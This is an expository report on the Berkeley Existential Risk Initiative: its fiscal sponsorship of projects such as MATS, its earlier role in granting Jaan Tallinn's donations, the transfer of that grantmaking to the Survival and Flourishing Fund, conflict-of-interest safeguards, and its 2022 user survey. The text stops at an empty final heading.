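A project under fiscal sponsorship has no university supporting it, so its sponsor has to hold its whole budget and answer for it to the tax authorities and the courts. CHAI, by contrast, would still have its offices, salaries and employer without BERI's help. Sponsorship lets a project's founders start work without creating their own charity, which in the United States would mean incorporating, appointing a board, applying to the IRS for tax-exempt status and filing a return every year.

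BERI's account of this work has changed over the years. Until July 2022, the EA Forum's entry on BERI described it as taking ethical and legal responsibility for important projects, which is close to a definition of fiscal sponsorship. Bernath, editing as sawyer, then replaced those words with a description of free services for university groups. In January 2024, BERI still called those groups its main focus, although most of its program spending the year before had gone to MATS. Its 2026 home page mentions both university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects.

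### Accepting a project

A charity may spend money only on its own purposes, so a sponsor has to adopt a project as part of its work. *Fiscal sponsorship information*, a guide for applicants from the Bush Foundation, a Minnesota grantmaker, lists three terms that every sponsorship agreement must contain. First, the sponsor confirms, preferably by a board vote, that the project serves the sponsor's charitable purpose. Second, the sponsor keeps complete control of the money and has no legal duty to spend it on the project. Third, the agreement states how the arrangement can end.

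The clause on control may alarm founders who have just raised a million dollars, but it follows from the same tax principle that requires BERI to be able to refuse a professor's purchase. A donor's restriction still limits how the sponsor can use the money, and a sponsor that kept one project's grant for itself would have trouble attracting other projects.

Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that some sponsors supervise a project closely and restrict its spending, while others leave it more freedom. BERI expects its next deputy director to evaluate promising new projects, manage the sponsorship agreements and report to the board every quarter, according to its 2026 job advertisement.

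In comprehensive sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, like a department of a company. In a lighter form, the project is a separate legal entity, and the sponsor passes grants on to it and checks how it spends them. BERI seems to have used both for MATS. It reported MATS's costs as its own program spending in its tax returns, which fits the comprehensive form. But in late 2023, SFF also recommended $97,000 for a separate company, MATS London Ltd, with BERI as the receiving charity.

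### Receiving grants

As the grantee, the sponsor signs the grant agreement and is responsible for meeting its terms. This can make public records confusing. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $2,641,368 to BERI for its "collaboration" with another nonprofit, AI Safety Support, on MATS. But MATS calls its arrangement with BERI fiscal sponsorship.

BERI has to keep a separate budget for each project and watch its cash flow, because a promised grant may come late or in installments tied to milestones. Matching pledges are even harder to plan around. In 2026 SFF recommended $121,000 for the ILINA Program outright and pledged another $459,000 on condition that the program raised money elsewhere. If BERI hired staff expecting the full $580,000 and the other donors did not give, it could not pay all of them from the project's funds.

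### Payroll and compliance

NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a legal guide for New York nonprofits, lists services a sponsor may provide, including payroll, benefits, insurance, training, legal advice, bookkeeping, tax filings and office space. Of these, BERI is least likely to provide office space, because it works entirely remotely.

In a university collaboration, the professor in charge stays on the university's payroll. The director of a sponsored project, however, may be employed by the sponsor, which then sets the director's pay and could, as a last resort, dismiss the person who founded the project.

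Staff abroad need a different employment arrangement. BERI's *Program Manager, AI Evaluation*, an advertisement for a ten-month job running an international course, offers candidates outside the United States employment through an employer of record. This is a company that legally employs the worker, usually in the worker's own country, and handles local taxes and benefits while the client directs the work. Using one costs more than hiring a freelancer but avoids most of the risk of misclassifying an employee as a contractor.

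The limits on lobbying by US charities apply to each charity as a whole, so if BERI sponsors two policy projects, lobbying by one reduces how much the other may do. When a professor lobbies as part of a university job, the university is responsible instead.

BERI also can't supply everything a university would. A sponsored project has no library subscriptions or doctoral students, and it may need to pay a commercial ethics board if it studies human volunteers. Universities can apply for H-1B visas outside the annual lottery that most other employers must enter.

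### Fees

BERI's services to university groups have been free. Fiscal sponsors usually charge a fee, which according to NYLPI is typically monthly or annual and based on the donations a project receives. BERI's advertisement mentions sponsorship agreements but does not give a price.

Convergence Analysis, an AI safety nonprofit that SFF also lists as a sponsor, quotes a fee of about 7 percent of a project's spending in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. A similar fee would roughly cover BERI's management costs.

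What a project pays its sponsor depends on whether the fee is charged on donations or on spending. If a project receives $100,000 and spends half of it in the first year, a 7 percent fee on donations costs $7,000 that year, while the same fee on spending costs $3,500. The total is the same if the project eventually spends everything. If the project leaves early, a sponsor that charged on donations has collected fees on money it never spent.

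### How MATS left

MATS is the best-documented case of a project leaving BERI. MATS's *Financial Transparency* dates BERI's sponsorship to before 2024 and links to the new charity's articles of incorporation, bylaws and application for tax exemption, and to the IRS letter granting the exemption. It also includes a Form 990-N for 2023, the short notice the IRS accepts from charities with very little income. The new corporation therefore existed in 2023, while BERI was still handling the program's money.

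BERI then passed on $1.95 million in stages. It sent $1,000 on January 29, 2024, presumably to test the bank details, and $499,000 four days later. It sent $500,000 in May, another $500,000 in June, and the final $450,000 in March 2025. Eight days after the June 2024 payment, MATS received $3 million from Coefficient Giving without BERI's involvement.

The separation took longer than MATS's date suggests. BERI spent $3.22 million on MATS in 2024, and at least about $1.7 million of that must have gone to the program itself, even if the total includes everything BERI passed on to the new charity that year. A project can't move all at once when its employees, contracts and half-spent grants are in its sponsor's name.

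MATS reported about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, more than three times BERI's income in 2024. If MATS had stayed, BERI would have mainly administered one training program.

### The projects of 2026

In its 2026 round, SFF named BERI as the receiving charity for four projects that it did not list under a university:

| Project | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
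| Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 | $1,246,000 | $206,000 |
| ILINA Program | $121,000 | – | $459,000 |
| GreenEarth | $197,000 | $181,000 | $82,000 |
| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | $186,000 | – | $39,000 |
| Total | $653,000 | $1,427,000 | $786,000 |

The Oxford China Policy Lab has been with BERI longest. SFF recommended $10,000 for it in late 2022, $253,000 a year later, $219,000 in 2024, and $480,000 plus a matching pledge in 2025. The ILINA Program, which supports African researchers working on AI, first appeared on SFF's list in 2025, with $369,000. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge who earned his first law degree in Nairobi, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. The other two projects are new to SFF's list in 2026.

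The four projects may not all be formally sponsored, because a receiving charity may be accepting one grant for a group hosted by another organization. SFF often labels BERI's university work as a collaboration, for example "BERI-CLTC Collaboration" for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and it gives none of the four projects this label. This is only weak evidence that they are not university work, since SFF also omits the label for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

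The Oxford China Policy Lab is the hardest to classify, because its researchers have ties to the University of Oxford. In 2025 SFF recommended a grant to the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative through Oxford's own development trust. The policy lab's money went through BERI in the same round, so the lab is probably run outside the university's administration. ILINA, GreenEarth and the Conflict Superintelligence Institute look more like sponsored projects, but MATS is the only BERI project whose description of itself makes its status clear.

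### Other sponsors in the same list

Convergence Analysis divides the work with its sponsored projects much as BERI does. Convergence holds the grants, pays the team, files the tax returns and reports the balance, while the project raises its own money, recruits its own people and does the research. Convergence promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call, and wants projects that will start within six months and spend at least $100,000 a year.

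The minimum makes sense given the size of the fee. A project that spends $100,000 brings in about $7,000, which has to cover drafting an agreement, keeping separate books and answering questions all year. A project that spends $20,000 would bring in $1,400 and require much of the same work. BERI may be more willing to start small, since it received $10,000 from SFF for the Oxford China Policy Lab in 2022, though the lab may have had other funding.

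Ashgro is another fiscal sponsor, and its projects are mostly smaller than BERI's. In 2026 SFF recommended $641,000, not counting matching pledges, for five projects through Ashgro, including AI Safety Camp and the website AISafety.com, an average of about $128,000 each. BERI's four projects averaged $520,000, or $228,000 without the Oxford China Policy Lab.

Rethink Priorities does its own research and also hosts other groups. In 2024 it was the receiving charity for SFF's grants to Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. By 2026 all three received SFF's money through their own organizations, so MATS's departure from BERI was not unusual. Some sponsors plan from the start for projects to become independent. *Announcing SparkWell* describes a program from the nonprofit Anti Entropy that combines mentoring with temporary sponsorship, so that founders can test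 an idea before they set up an organization.

### What changes for BERI

In 2021, every SFF recommendation through BERI was for a university group. In 2026, SFF recommended $2.08 million for the four projects in the table and $386,000 for two university groups, not counting matching pledges or general support for BERI itself. Most of this difference comes from the Oxford China Policy Lab. If the Lab is counted as a university group, the totals are $1.78 million for university groups and $685,000 for the other three projects.

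Sponsored projects make BERI less dependent on universities' goodwill, because no faculty can freeze the projects' hiring, as Oxford's did with FHI, or keep BERI's staff out of the building. But the projects also expose BERI to more risk. Under comprehensive sponsorship, BERI is liable for each project's debts, and anyone who sues over one project is suing BERI, which also holds the other projects' money.

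Late grants are a more ordinary risk. If the Oxford China Policy Lab spent its $1,395,000 evenly over a year, covering its spending for three months while a grant was delayed would take about $349,000, or 39 percent of the unrestricted money BERI held at the end of 2024. BERI's few core staff also have little time to notice that a project is overspending, though in 2026 BERI expected to add several people within a year.

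### BERI's totals for 2026

BERI's home page reports more than 150 groups and projects, more than 550 people, and more than $33 million in program spending since 2017. The count of people combines researchers, staff, contractors and grant recipients. BERI spent $6.94 million on MATS across 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of the $33 million, so the average per group would be a poor guide to spending on a typical one.

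In April 2026 BERI wrote that it had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", which could mean grants it received or grants it paid out. Either would be an increase from 2024, since the figure is higher than both its total income and its total spending that year.

The $33 million figure is plausible, since BERI's tax returns show total spending of $31.2 million by the end of 2024, including management costs. But the figure is not comparable with the "over $6 million of administrative and operational support" that BERI reported in July 2023, because BERI had already spent $16.7 million in all by the end of 2022, much of it on grants from Tallinn's donations. According to the tax returns, BERI's cumulative spending rose by 87 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, whereas comparing the two reported figures would suggest that its work had grown more than fivefold in about three years.

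## BERI as the vehicle for Jaan Tallinn's grants, and the transfer to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Much of BERI's early spending went to grants rather than services for universities. From September 2017 to August 2019, Jaan Tallinn donated money to BERI, which granted it to other organizations and to individuals. Critch was central to this work. Around the time he handed over daily management of BERI, most of the grantmaking moved to SFF.

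### Why a donor would use a charity

A donor giving millions of dollars to a small field has to find candidates, check their plans, sign agreements and follow up on the results, but a charity can take over this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its purpose similarly, as organizing applications and evaluations to help donors decide where to give. In Tallinn's case, the expertise came largely from Critch. When BERI announced the end of the arrangement, it called him "instrumental" in making the grants.

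BERI also held the money, which SFF later did not, so Tallinn could make a large gift before anybody had chosen all the recipients. BERI took about two years to spend most of the money it held at the end of 2017. It could also pay individuals, which takes more legal work than paying another charity.

In exchange, the donor gives up legal control. BERI's directors had to be free to refuse a grant Tallinn wanted, just as they could refuse a professor's purchase. But a charity that hopes for another gift has a reason to listen to the donor.

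### Grants to organizations

BERI announced its grants program on September 25, 2017, together with its first two grants. One went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Critch's former employer. The other went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found and that works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. The *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists these grants for the program's first half-year, taken mostly from BERI's own updates:

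| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | – |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | – |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | – |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
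| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 | – |
| January 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | $800,000 | General support, to help it buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, a new version of a discussion site |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

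These grants total $1,375,000. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops meant to improve people's reasoning, received $1 million of this. Critch co-founded CFAR.

The grants dated 2017 total $470,000, about 70 percent of the $668,662 that BERI spent that year, according to its 2017 tax return. BERI had set out to help university researchers, but in its first year it spent most of its money on grants to organizations outside universities.

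Tallinn gave about $5 million to the grants program in December 2017, after the program had approved $270,000 in grants. SFF writes that his donations funded BERI's grants to organizations, so he had presumably donated before then.

MIRI, one of the recipients, confirmed the December grant. Its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that 341 donors had given $2.5 million and listed BERI among the largest. BERI gave $100,000, 4 percent of the total. MIRI thanked BERI by name but did not mention Tallinn. When donors give through another organization, readers of a recipient's acknowledgments may not learn whose money it was.

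BERI also started two smaller programs. In December 2017 it announced experimental grants for computing. In April 2018 it created the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, which Anna Salamon of CFAR managed as a BERI volunteer. The announcement included no specific plans.

The later grants are harder to trace individually. Intellispect, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists $5.92 million in BERI grants from 2018 to 2022. Impala, a grants database, lists BERI's two largest recipients as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with $2.5 million in total, and CFAR, with $1.7 million. Together, these equal about 70 percent of the $5.92 million, although the databases may not cover exactly the same years. The community foundation's money was probably meant for SFF, which keeps its donor-advised fund there. CFAR had received $1 million by March 2018, so about $700,000 must have come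 later.

### The BERI Support Fund

In January 2018, a month after Tallinn's large gift, BERI's leaders incorporated a second charity, the BERI Support Fund, which was supposed to bring more oversight to the grantmaking. Rice added "(how?)" when he recorded this in his timeline. The fund's 2018 tax return, in the copy at Siviq, partly answers his question.

The fund was a Type I supporting organization, a charity that the law treats as public because another public charity controls it, much as a parent company controls a subsidiary. BERI could appoint a majority of the fund's directors, and the fund's statement of purpose barred donors and anyone related to them from controlling it. Donors may control private foundations that they fund, so this rule left Tallinn with less control over the money than he could have had through a foundation of his own.

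The fund had its own board and kept minutes of its meetings. Every director, officer and key employee had to sign a statement each year disclosing financial interests and family relationships that could create a conflict. In principle, a grant from the fund therefore needed the approval of people who had declared their interests and whom the donor could not remove.

In practice the fund was not very independent of BERI. Its three directors were Critch (president), McKenzie Ashkie (treasurer) and Raymond Arnold (secretary). Critch spent about half an hour a week on the fund, compared with nearly eight hours on BERI. The fund had no employees, and BERI did most of its administrative work. The other two directors could outvote Critch, but BERI, which he also led, could replace most of the board.

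The fund reported all three directors as independent. The tax form defines independence mainly by pay and business dealings, so an unpaid president of both charities can qualify. The label is harder to justify for the treasurer, who earned $13,079 from BERI that year. The fund also had no audit and no whistleblower policy.

The fund may also have had a tax purpose. Most of a single $5 million gift would not count as public support when BERI had to show that it was still a public charity. A supporting organization does not have to pass that test, so Tallinn could have given large sums to the fund without putting BERI's status at risk.

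In 2018, the fund received property worth $1,532,801 from a donor whose name is withheld. It sold the property for $1,513,378, a loss of about 1 percent. The only foreign activity it reported was fundraising in Europe, which would be consistent with the donor being Tallinn.

The fund made no grants in its first year. It began investigating some but did not finish, and spent only $3,984, on office expenses. The $800,000 for CFAR's venue, the largest early grant to any organization in the table above, therefore came from BERI itself, in the same month the fund was incorporated.

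The fund spent most of its money over the next two years. In 2019 it spent $1.10 million and took in $340,849, which left it with $749,676. By the start of 2021 it had $16,680, and it granted the rest that year, according to Siviq's copy of the 2021 return. The fund had closed, according to BERI's 2022 return.

### The 2018 Project Grants

BERI also used Tallinn's donations for a 2018 competition that invited individuals anywhere in the world to propose projects relevant to BERI's mission by June 30. It wanted people who needed less oversight than a typical contractor. Some would cut back their hours at an existing job to work seriously on existential risk, and others would use their free time.

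An anonymous committee of at least three people was to choose the winners. Each member needed at least a year of experience in leadership, management or research at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21 percent of the committee had to come from outside BERI. A committee of three therefore needed only one outsider, whom two BERI members could outvote, while a committee of five needed two.

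The committee would rank the projects and fund them from the top until it had used up the $750,000 budget, which BERI might adjust if the applications were unusually good or bad.

#### How much one person could receive

BERI set two yearly limits, both of which depended on the share of full-time work that the person would spend on the project. If that share is *s*, then:

total grant ≤ $300,000 × *s*

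salary ≤ $150,000 × *s*

The total includes both the salary and the project's expenses. For someone who spends 20 percent of full time on the project, or one eight-hour day a week, the limits are:

total: $300,000 × 0.2 = $60,000

salary: $150,000 × 0.2 = $30,000

For someone who spends 40 percent, or two days a week, both limits double:

total: $300,000 × 0.4 = $120,000

salary: $150,000 × 0.4 = $60,000

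In BERI's 20 percent example, $60,000 is the most the person can receive in total. In its 40 percent example, the person can receive more than $60,000, but anything above that has to go to expenses such as software, travel or an assistant.

A philosopher who needed funding only for their own time could therefore get at most half of the advertised maximum. The salary limit works out to about $72 an hour, based on a 40-hour full-time week, regardless of the share of time worked. That is well above what BERI later offered its research assistants on AI standards, so the limit left room to pay experienced people.

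A separate rule required applicants to be able to limit their total work, including the BERI project, to 50 hours a week. Someone with a 40-hour job could work one day a week for BERI, for a total of 48 hours. Two days would bring the total to 56, so the applicant would have to cut at least six hours from the other job and get the employer's written agreement.

Winners could leave part of the grant with BERI, which would pay contractors or reimburse expenses for them, instead of receiving that part as income. In the 40 percent case, a winner could take $60,000 as salary and have BERI spend the other $60,000. BERI already provided a similar service to university groups, but winners did not need a university affiliation to use this one.

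#### Employers and failed projects

The first phase ended with the June deadline. BERI planned to tell the top applicants by August 31 that it had chosen them, then give them time to negotiate with their employers. If some could not reach an agreement within four weeks, BERI might invite people from a shortlist instead.

Ownership of the results could complicate these negotiations. If the employer was a university or another public charity, BERI gave up all its claims, because it wanted to keep negotiations simple and was glad to see other charities gain knowledge about existential risk. BERI would not do this for a company, but an applicant from a company could submit terms from the employer for the committee to consider.

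A winner who did not finish had to explain what went wrong and what they had learned. BERI could ask for the money back if it thought the person had not made a strong effort and the lessons were not particularly valuable. A reader on the EA Forum, where BERI had posted the rules, objected that this could undermine the program. The reader thought much of the program's value would come from making people financially secure enough to take on worthwhile projects, and that people who feared having to repay the money after six or 12 months would not feel secure.

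BERI replied that it would rarely ask for money back and that it expected several projects to fail. It offered nervous winners monthly or quarterly check-ins, or an agreement beforehand on what would count as a strong effort. That is a fair answer for a winner who asks, but does little for someone who reads the rule and decides not to apply. BERI also had some reason to keep the rule, because it is harder to show that a grant served a charitable purpose when the recipient is a person working alone than when it is an organization that publishes accounts.

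#### The results

According to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, a listing for grant seekers, BERI received 55 applications and made 18 awards totaling $799,465, which was $49,465 over its planned budget. The awards averaged about $44,400 and ranged from $1,900 to $150,000, half the $300,000 limit for a full-time project.

According to the same listing, the review took about 77 hours in total, or 84 minutes per application. That allowed each of the three committee members an average of 28 minutes per application, including time to contact references and consult advisors. This is enough time to reject a weak proposal but not to examine a difficult one closely. The committee then sent its choices to another BERI committee and the board of directors for approval.

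The committee's criteria included the applicant's past work, the project's cost-effectiveness and possible harms, and what would happen if BERI did not fund it. When Beckstead made the first grant to BERI itself, he had not closely checked what would happen without it.

The grants covered subjects ranging from technical AI safety and AI policy to platforms for predicting existential risks. To build a community among researchers, BERI also funded "circling", a conversation practice in which members of a small group talk about what they are feeling in the moment. BERI recognized some faults in the grant process, such as unclear reference forms, and planned to fix them in later rounds.

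### The hand-off in August 2019

BERI did not hold another competition on this scale for Tallinn's money. In a statement that Griffes shared on August 27, 2019, BERI announced that one or more separate teams would take over its role in distributing Tallinn's donations to charities. Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably continue to advise Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other organizations.

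BERI therefore stopped choosing which charities received Tallinn's money. It continued to provide services to university groups and to make grants to individuals as part of those collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to fund another competition like the Project Grants.

Grantmaking and supporting university research groups required different skills. The grantmaking depended heavily on Critch, who was about to leave BERI's daily management to Bernath, so it makes sense that the grants followed Critch. The split also made BERI easier to explain to donors and universities. A research group could now ask BERI for a contractor without dealing with an organization that might also be judging its grant application.

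Under the new arrangement, SFF could at first pay only charities, because it kept its money in a donor-advised fund and US law penalizes such funds for making grants to individuals. It could still support a person by paying an institution. In early 2020, for example, SFF recommended that Tallinn give Johns Hopkins University $30,000 so that Griffes, who had shared BERI's statement, could study mental health there. Independent researchers who had no institution to receive the money could not be funded this way.

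BERI took about three more years to finish its work as a grantmaker. In 2022, according to its tax return, it finished administering the last grants to individuals and gave the remaining money to another organization for a similar program. That money was probably the $20,996 it sent to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a fiscal sponsor, for a project called Survival and Flourishing. It also closed the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative and passed on the money left over, probably the $70,125 that went to CFAR for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong.

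BERI still makes some grants. In 2024 it granted $2.06 million to five organizations, including $250,000 to Stanford and $25,000 to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Nearly three-quarters of this was money that MATS took with it when it became independent. BERI recorded all five as subgrants, which usually pass on part of a grant that a donor gave for a particular purpose.

### SFF's start

SFF's first $2 million or so came from BERI's program of grants to organizations and made up more than half of BERI's 2019 spending. Impala's figure of $2.5 million for the community foundation suggests that BERI may have sent more later.

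SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects and evaluates applications. The name refers to a website and a donor-advised fund rather than a standalone charity. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, processes some payments and develops the software for evaluating grants.

SFF's first round fell in the third quarter of 2019, so its organizers were ready almost as soon as BERI announced the hand-off. They recommended six grants:

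$280,000 + $110,000 + $40,000 + $130,000 + $60,000 + $260,000 = $880,000

The largest grant, $280,000, was for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. CFAR received $110,000 for itself and $260,000 for LessWrong. The other grants were for the Future of Life Institute ($130,000), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ($60,000) and CSER ($40,000).

Applications for the next round closed on October 4, and the planned budget was $1 million to $2 million. SFF recommended 14 grants totaling $920,000, just below that range. The average grant was about $66,000, down from about $147,000 in the previous round. The largest grants were $160,000 for the Longevity Research Institute and $150,000 for CFAR, and the smallest was $10,000 for a group that studies how to feed people after a global disaster.

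Together, the two rounds used $1.8 million of the initial $2 million or so. The recipients were more varied than in BERI's first half-year, but CFAR still received a large share, $520,000 or 29 percent, half of it for LessWrong.

SFF soon began advising donors as well as distributing the money it had received from BERI. In the first half of 2020 it recommended $1.82 million in grants, more than the $1.5 million maximum its organizers had expected. About half was to come directly from Tallinn, $250,000 from McCaleb, and the rest from SFF's own fund. Tallinn had given BERI money before it chose the grants, but donors could now use SFF's evaluations without giving SFF the money first.

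In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn announced a page that explained his giving policies and a concrete pledge for 2020 to 2024. He then published an overview of his philanthropy for each of those years. One reader of the pledge asked for a worked example of the S-Process, SFF's evaluation method, so that outsiders could comment on it.

### How the S-Process combines judgments

The name is short for "Simulation Process", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Each assessor, whom SFF calls a Recommender, estimates how valuable the first dollars would be to each applicant and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Software uses these estimates to simulate how the assessor would spend a budget, giving each successive dollar where the assessor thinks it would do the most good. The donor similarly estimates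 the value of letting each assessor direct more of his money, and can adjust the final amounts. The assessors discuss the applications and revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree. Suppose two assessors each direct $100,000. One would give it all to a laboratory, and the other would split it equally between the laboratory and a journal. In the simplest case, the laboratory gets $150,000 and the journal gets $50,000, even if the first assessor thinks the journal is worthless. BERI's Project Grants committee instead produced a single ranking, so a project that one member loved and two disliked would probably have received nothing.

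The S-Process is therefore better at funding unusual ideas, which matters in a field where informed people disagree about what helps. But one mistaken enthusiast can also fund something harmful more easily than in a committee, where the other members could rank the project low.

### Critch's overlapping roles

In 2019 and 2020, Critch was connected to almost every part of this system. He chaired BERI, worked at CHAI and had set up SFF, and BERI expected him to keep advising Tallinn. He had also helped develop the S-Process and co-founded CFAR, the largest early recipient of BERI's grants.

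SFF's late 2020 round is an example of how this could look to an outsider. SFF recommended that Tallinn give $779,000 to CHAI and $247,000 to BERI, together 38 percent of the $2.7 million it recommended to him in that round. CHAI (2020) reported $799,000 for itself and described BERI's grant as money for the collaboration between the two, while SFF lists it as general support. If CHAI was right about the purpose, both grants supported the center where Critch worked. In the next round, the fifth-largest recommendation to Tallinn was the $898,000 for Critch's own work at CHAI.

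None of this shows that Critch steered money to his own projects. The field was small in 2017, and anyone who knew it well enough to advise a donor had probably worked at several of the places that needed money. Tallinn had co-founded CSER and supported the creation of SFF, and he knew whom he was relying on. Critch's main ties were public, and SFF describes most of them in its biography of him.

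Other applicants had more reason to worry. A research group that had never met Critch was competing for Tallinn's money with groups that Critch had founded or worked for. Even if every assessor was fair, some strong applicants may have assumed that outsiders had no chance. The public also has a small stake, because the United States gives charities and their donors tax advantages and expects the money to serve a public purpose.

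SFF's later choices are some evidence that the early grants were not just favors. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended that Tallinn give CFAR $1.2 million, more than any other recipient, so a different group of people had also judged it worth funding. But these people might have come from the same circle and shared its blind spots. The ties also don't guarantee money, since SFF recommended nothing for BERI's general support in 2025 and only $5,000 for CFAR in 2026.

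### Safeguards and their limits

In two posts on his personal blog in 2017, Critch argued for deserving people's trust instead of just having a good reputation. That October, he applied the idea to BERI in a post about its ethics and oversight as it grew. The next month, BERI held two events, one in Berkeley and one online, where people could meet its staff. These steps show good intentions, but an organization also needs rules that work when its leaders misjudge their own motives.

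BERI had some safeguards against conflicts of interest. It had a conflict-of-interest policy and links to its yearly tax returns. Critch was unpaid, so a larger grant to BERI did not raise his pay there. For the Project Grants, BERI added at least one outsider to the committee and had its board approve the choices. But the committee was anonymous, so applicants could not check whether a member had a conflict. Anonymity also protects members from pressure by friends and disappointed applicants, which is a concern in a small field.

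SFF's main safeguard is its changing group of independent assessors. Tallinn's published priorities guide them, but they may support applications outside those priorities. In 2024, 12 people assessed applications for him in three tracks: Main, Fairness and Freedom. Six agreed to be named, including the writers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Outsiders can check the named assessors for ties to applicants, which they could not do for BERI's committee.

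SFF publishes its recommendations, so outsiders can also calculate figures like the 38 percent for CHAI and BERI. A list of grants is less useful for judging whether the process was fair, because it leaves out applicants who received nothing.

The separation between BERI and SFF is a safeguard. When BERI held Tallinn's money, the same board was responsible for BERI's own services and for grants to groups that might need them. Since 2019, BERI has had to apply for money as other groups do, and people outside BERI have assessed its applications. Critch's role has also shrunk, and he now runs HealthcareAgents, a company that promotes early access to AI in health care. Ethan Ashkie has led Survival and Flourishing Corp since 2023.

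### SFF in 2026

SFF now handles far more money than BERI ever did. For 2026 it planned a main round and three themed rounds, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in total. Survival and Flourishing Corp is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies check one another's security under independent supervision. Tallinn will pay at least $5 million of that, and up to $5 million more if other donors give twice as much.

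SFF expects the main round alone to distribute $63.64 million, up from an estimate of $14 million to $28 million, partly because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor. The $63.64 million is about 32 times the sum SFF started with and almost twice what BERI reports having spent on all its programs since 2017.

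## How well the support worked

The most direct evidence of whether BERI's support worked is a survey it ran in January 2022. BERI sent it to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time, and 28 answered anonymously. BERI mainly chose people it had helped recently (47 of the 58 had received help in 2021) and added some who had worked closely with it before then.

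### What users reported

BERI asked each person to think about their own projects that had received its help and to estimate three percentages. The average answers were:

| Share of the respondent's projects that | Average |
|---|---|
| would probably not have happened without BERI | 35% |
| would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54% |
| became slower or more difficult because of BERI | 1% |

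The first two figures add up to 89 percent, so BERI's help presumably made little difference to the other 11 percent of projects. The 1 percent average comes from one respondent who answered 20 percent, while the other 22 answered zero. Five more people skipped this question but answered the rest of the survey. If all five had said 20 percent, the average would still have been about 4 percent.

BERI published ten comments on what people liked and four on what they disliked, and left out one comment that it could not make anonymous. Of the four people who commented on dislikes, one wanted more of BERI and another could not think of anything. A third found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not" and thought it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition. The fourth was the person who lost BERI's help when they left an organization.

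Half of the ten favorable comments praise the respondent's contact at BERI for being quick, kind or good at solving problems. BERI had only one full-time core employee then, so most of this praise was probably for Bernath. The survey therefore partly reflects the work of a director who has since moved on. It also predates most of BERI's growth, and BERI's transparency page does not link to a newer survey.

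### Testing the 35 percent

The 35 percent figure is an average over people, not projects. BERI warns in a footnote that the results assume everyone had the same number of projects. Suppose one respondent had a single project and said it would not have happened without BERI, while another had nine and said all of them would have happened anyway. The average of their answers is 50 percent, but only one project in ten depended on BERI. If their answers were swapped, the average would still be 50 percent, but nine projects in ten would have depended on BERI.

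The 30 people who did not answer matter too. If all of them would have said 0 percent, the average for the whole group falls by half. If all of them would have said 100 percent, it almost doubles:

(28 × 35% + 30 × 0%) / 58 ≈ 17%

(28 × 35% + 30 × 100%) / 58 ≈ 69%

The true average for the 58 is probably somewhat below 35 percent, because someone who once got a monitor through BERI had less reason to fill in a survey than someone whose engineer was on its payroll. If the people who did not answer would have averaged 20 percent, for example, the overall average would be 27 percent.

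The finding that BERI helped at all is more reliable. Even if BERI made no difference to the projects of the 30 people who did not answer, the average share of projects it made possible or easier would be 43 percent.

That still relies on people guessing correctly what would have happened without BERI's help. A researcher who gave up on the university after two unanswered emails may sincerely believe it would never have hired a web designer, even though Berkeley's rules allow it. Respondents also had an incentive to be generous, because favorable results would help BERI raise money to continue a service they got for free. The survey's anonymity protected critics but didn't remove this incentive.

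### Why 35 percent would not show less risk

If the 35 percent is exactly right, it measures part of BERI's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened with its help and what would have happened without it. But BERI exists to reduce existential risk, and a project can depend entirely on BERI without reducing that risk.

For example, if a research center could not have built a new website without BERI, the website counts in full toward the 35 percent. But it reduces risk only if it leads somebody to do something useful, as when a student finds the center through the site and later solves a problem there. Most websites probably don't have that effect. A software library is more likely to reduce risk, but only if other researchers use it and their work makes AI systems safer. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, which could increase the risk.

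Without BERI's support, the people involved would also have done something else with their time. A professor who could not hire an engineer might have written a theoretical paper instead, and the paper might have been more valuable than the software. BERI's donors could likewise have given their money to independent researchers or to the universities. Showing that BERI was the better choice would require knowing how valuable the extra projects were per dollar, but the survey covered only what share of projects they made up.

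The 54 percent is even harder to interpret, because its significance depends on how much time BERI saved. If BERI made 54 of 100 projects easier, saving ten hours on each would give researchers 540 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work, while saving two hours on each would give them less than three weeks. In 2017 BERI had suggested hours saved as a measure it might agree on with researchers, but the 2022 survey did not ask about them.

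### Predictions and goals

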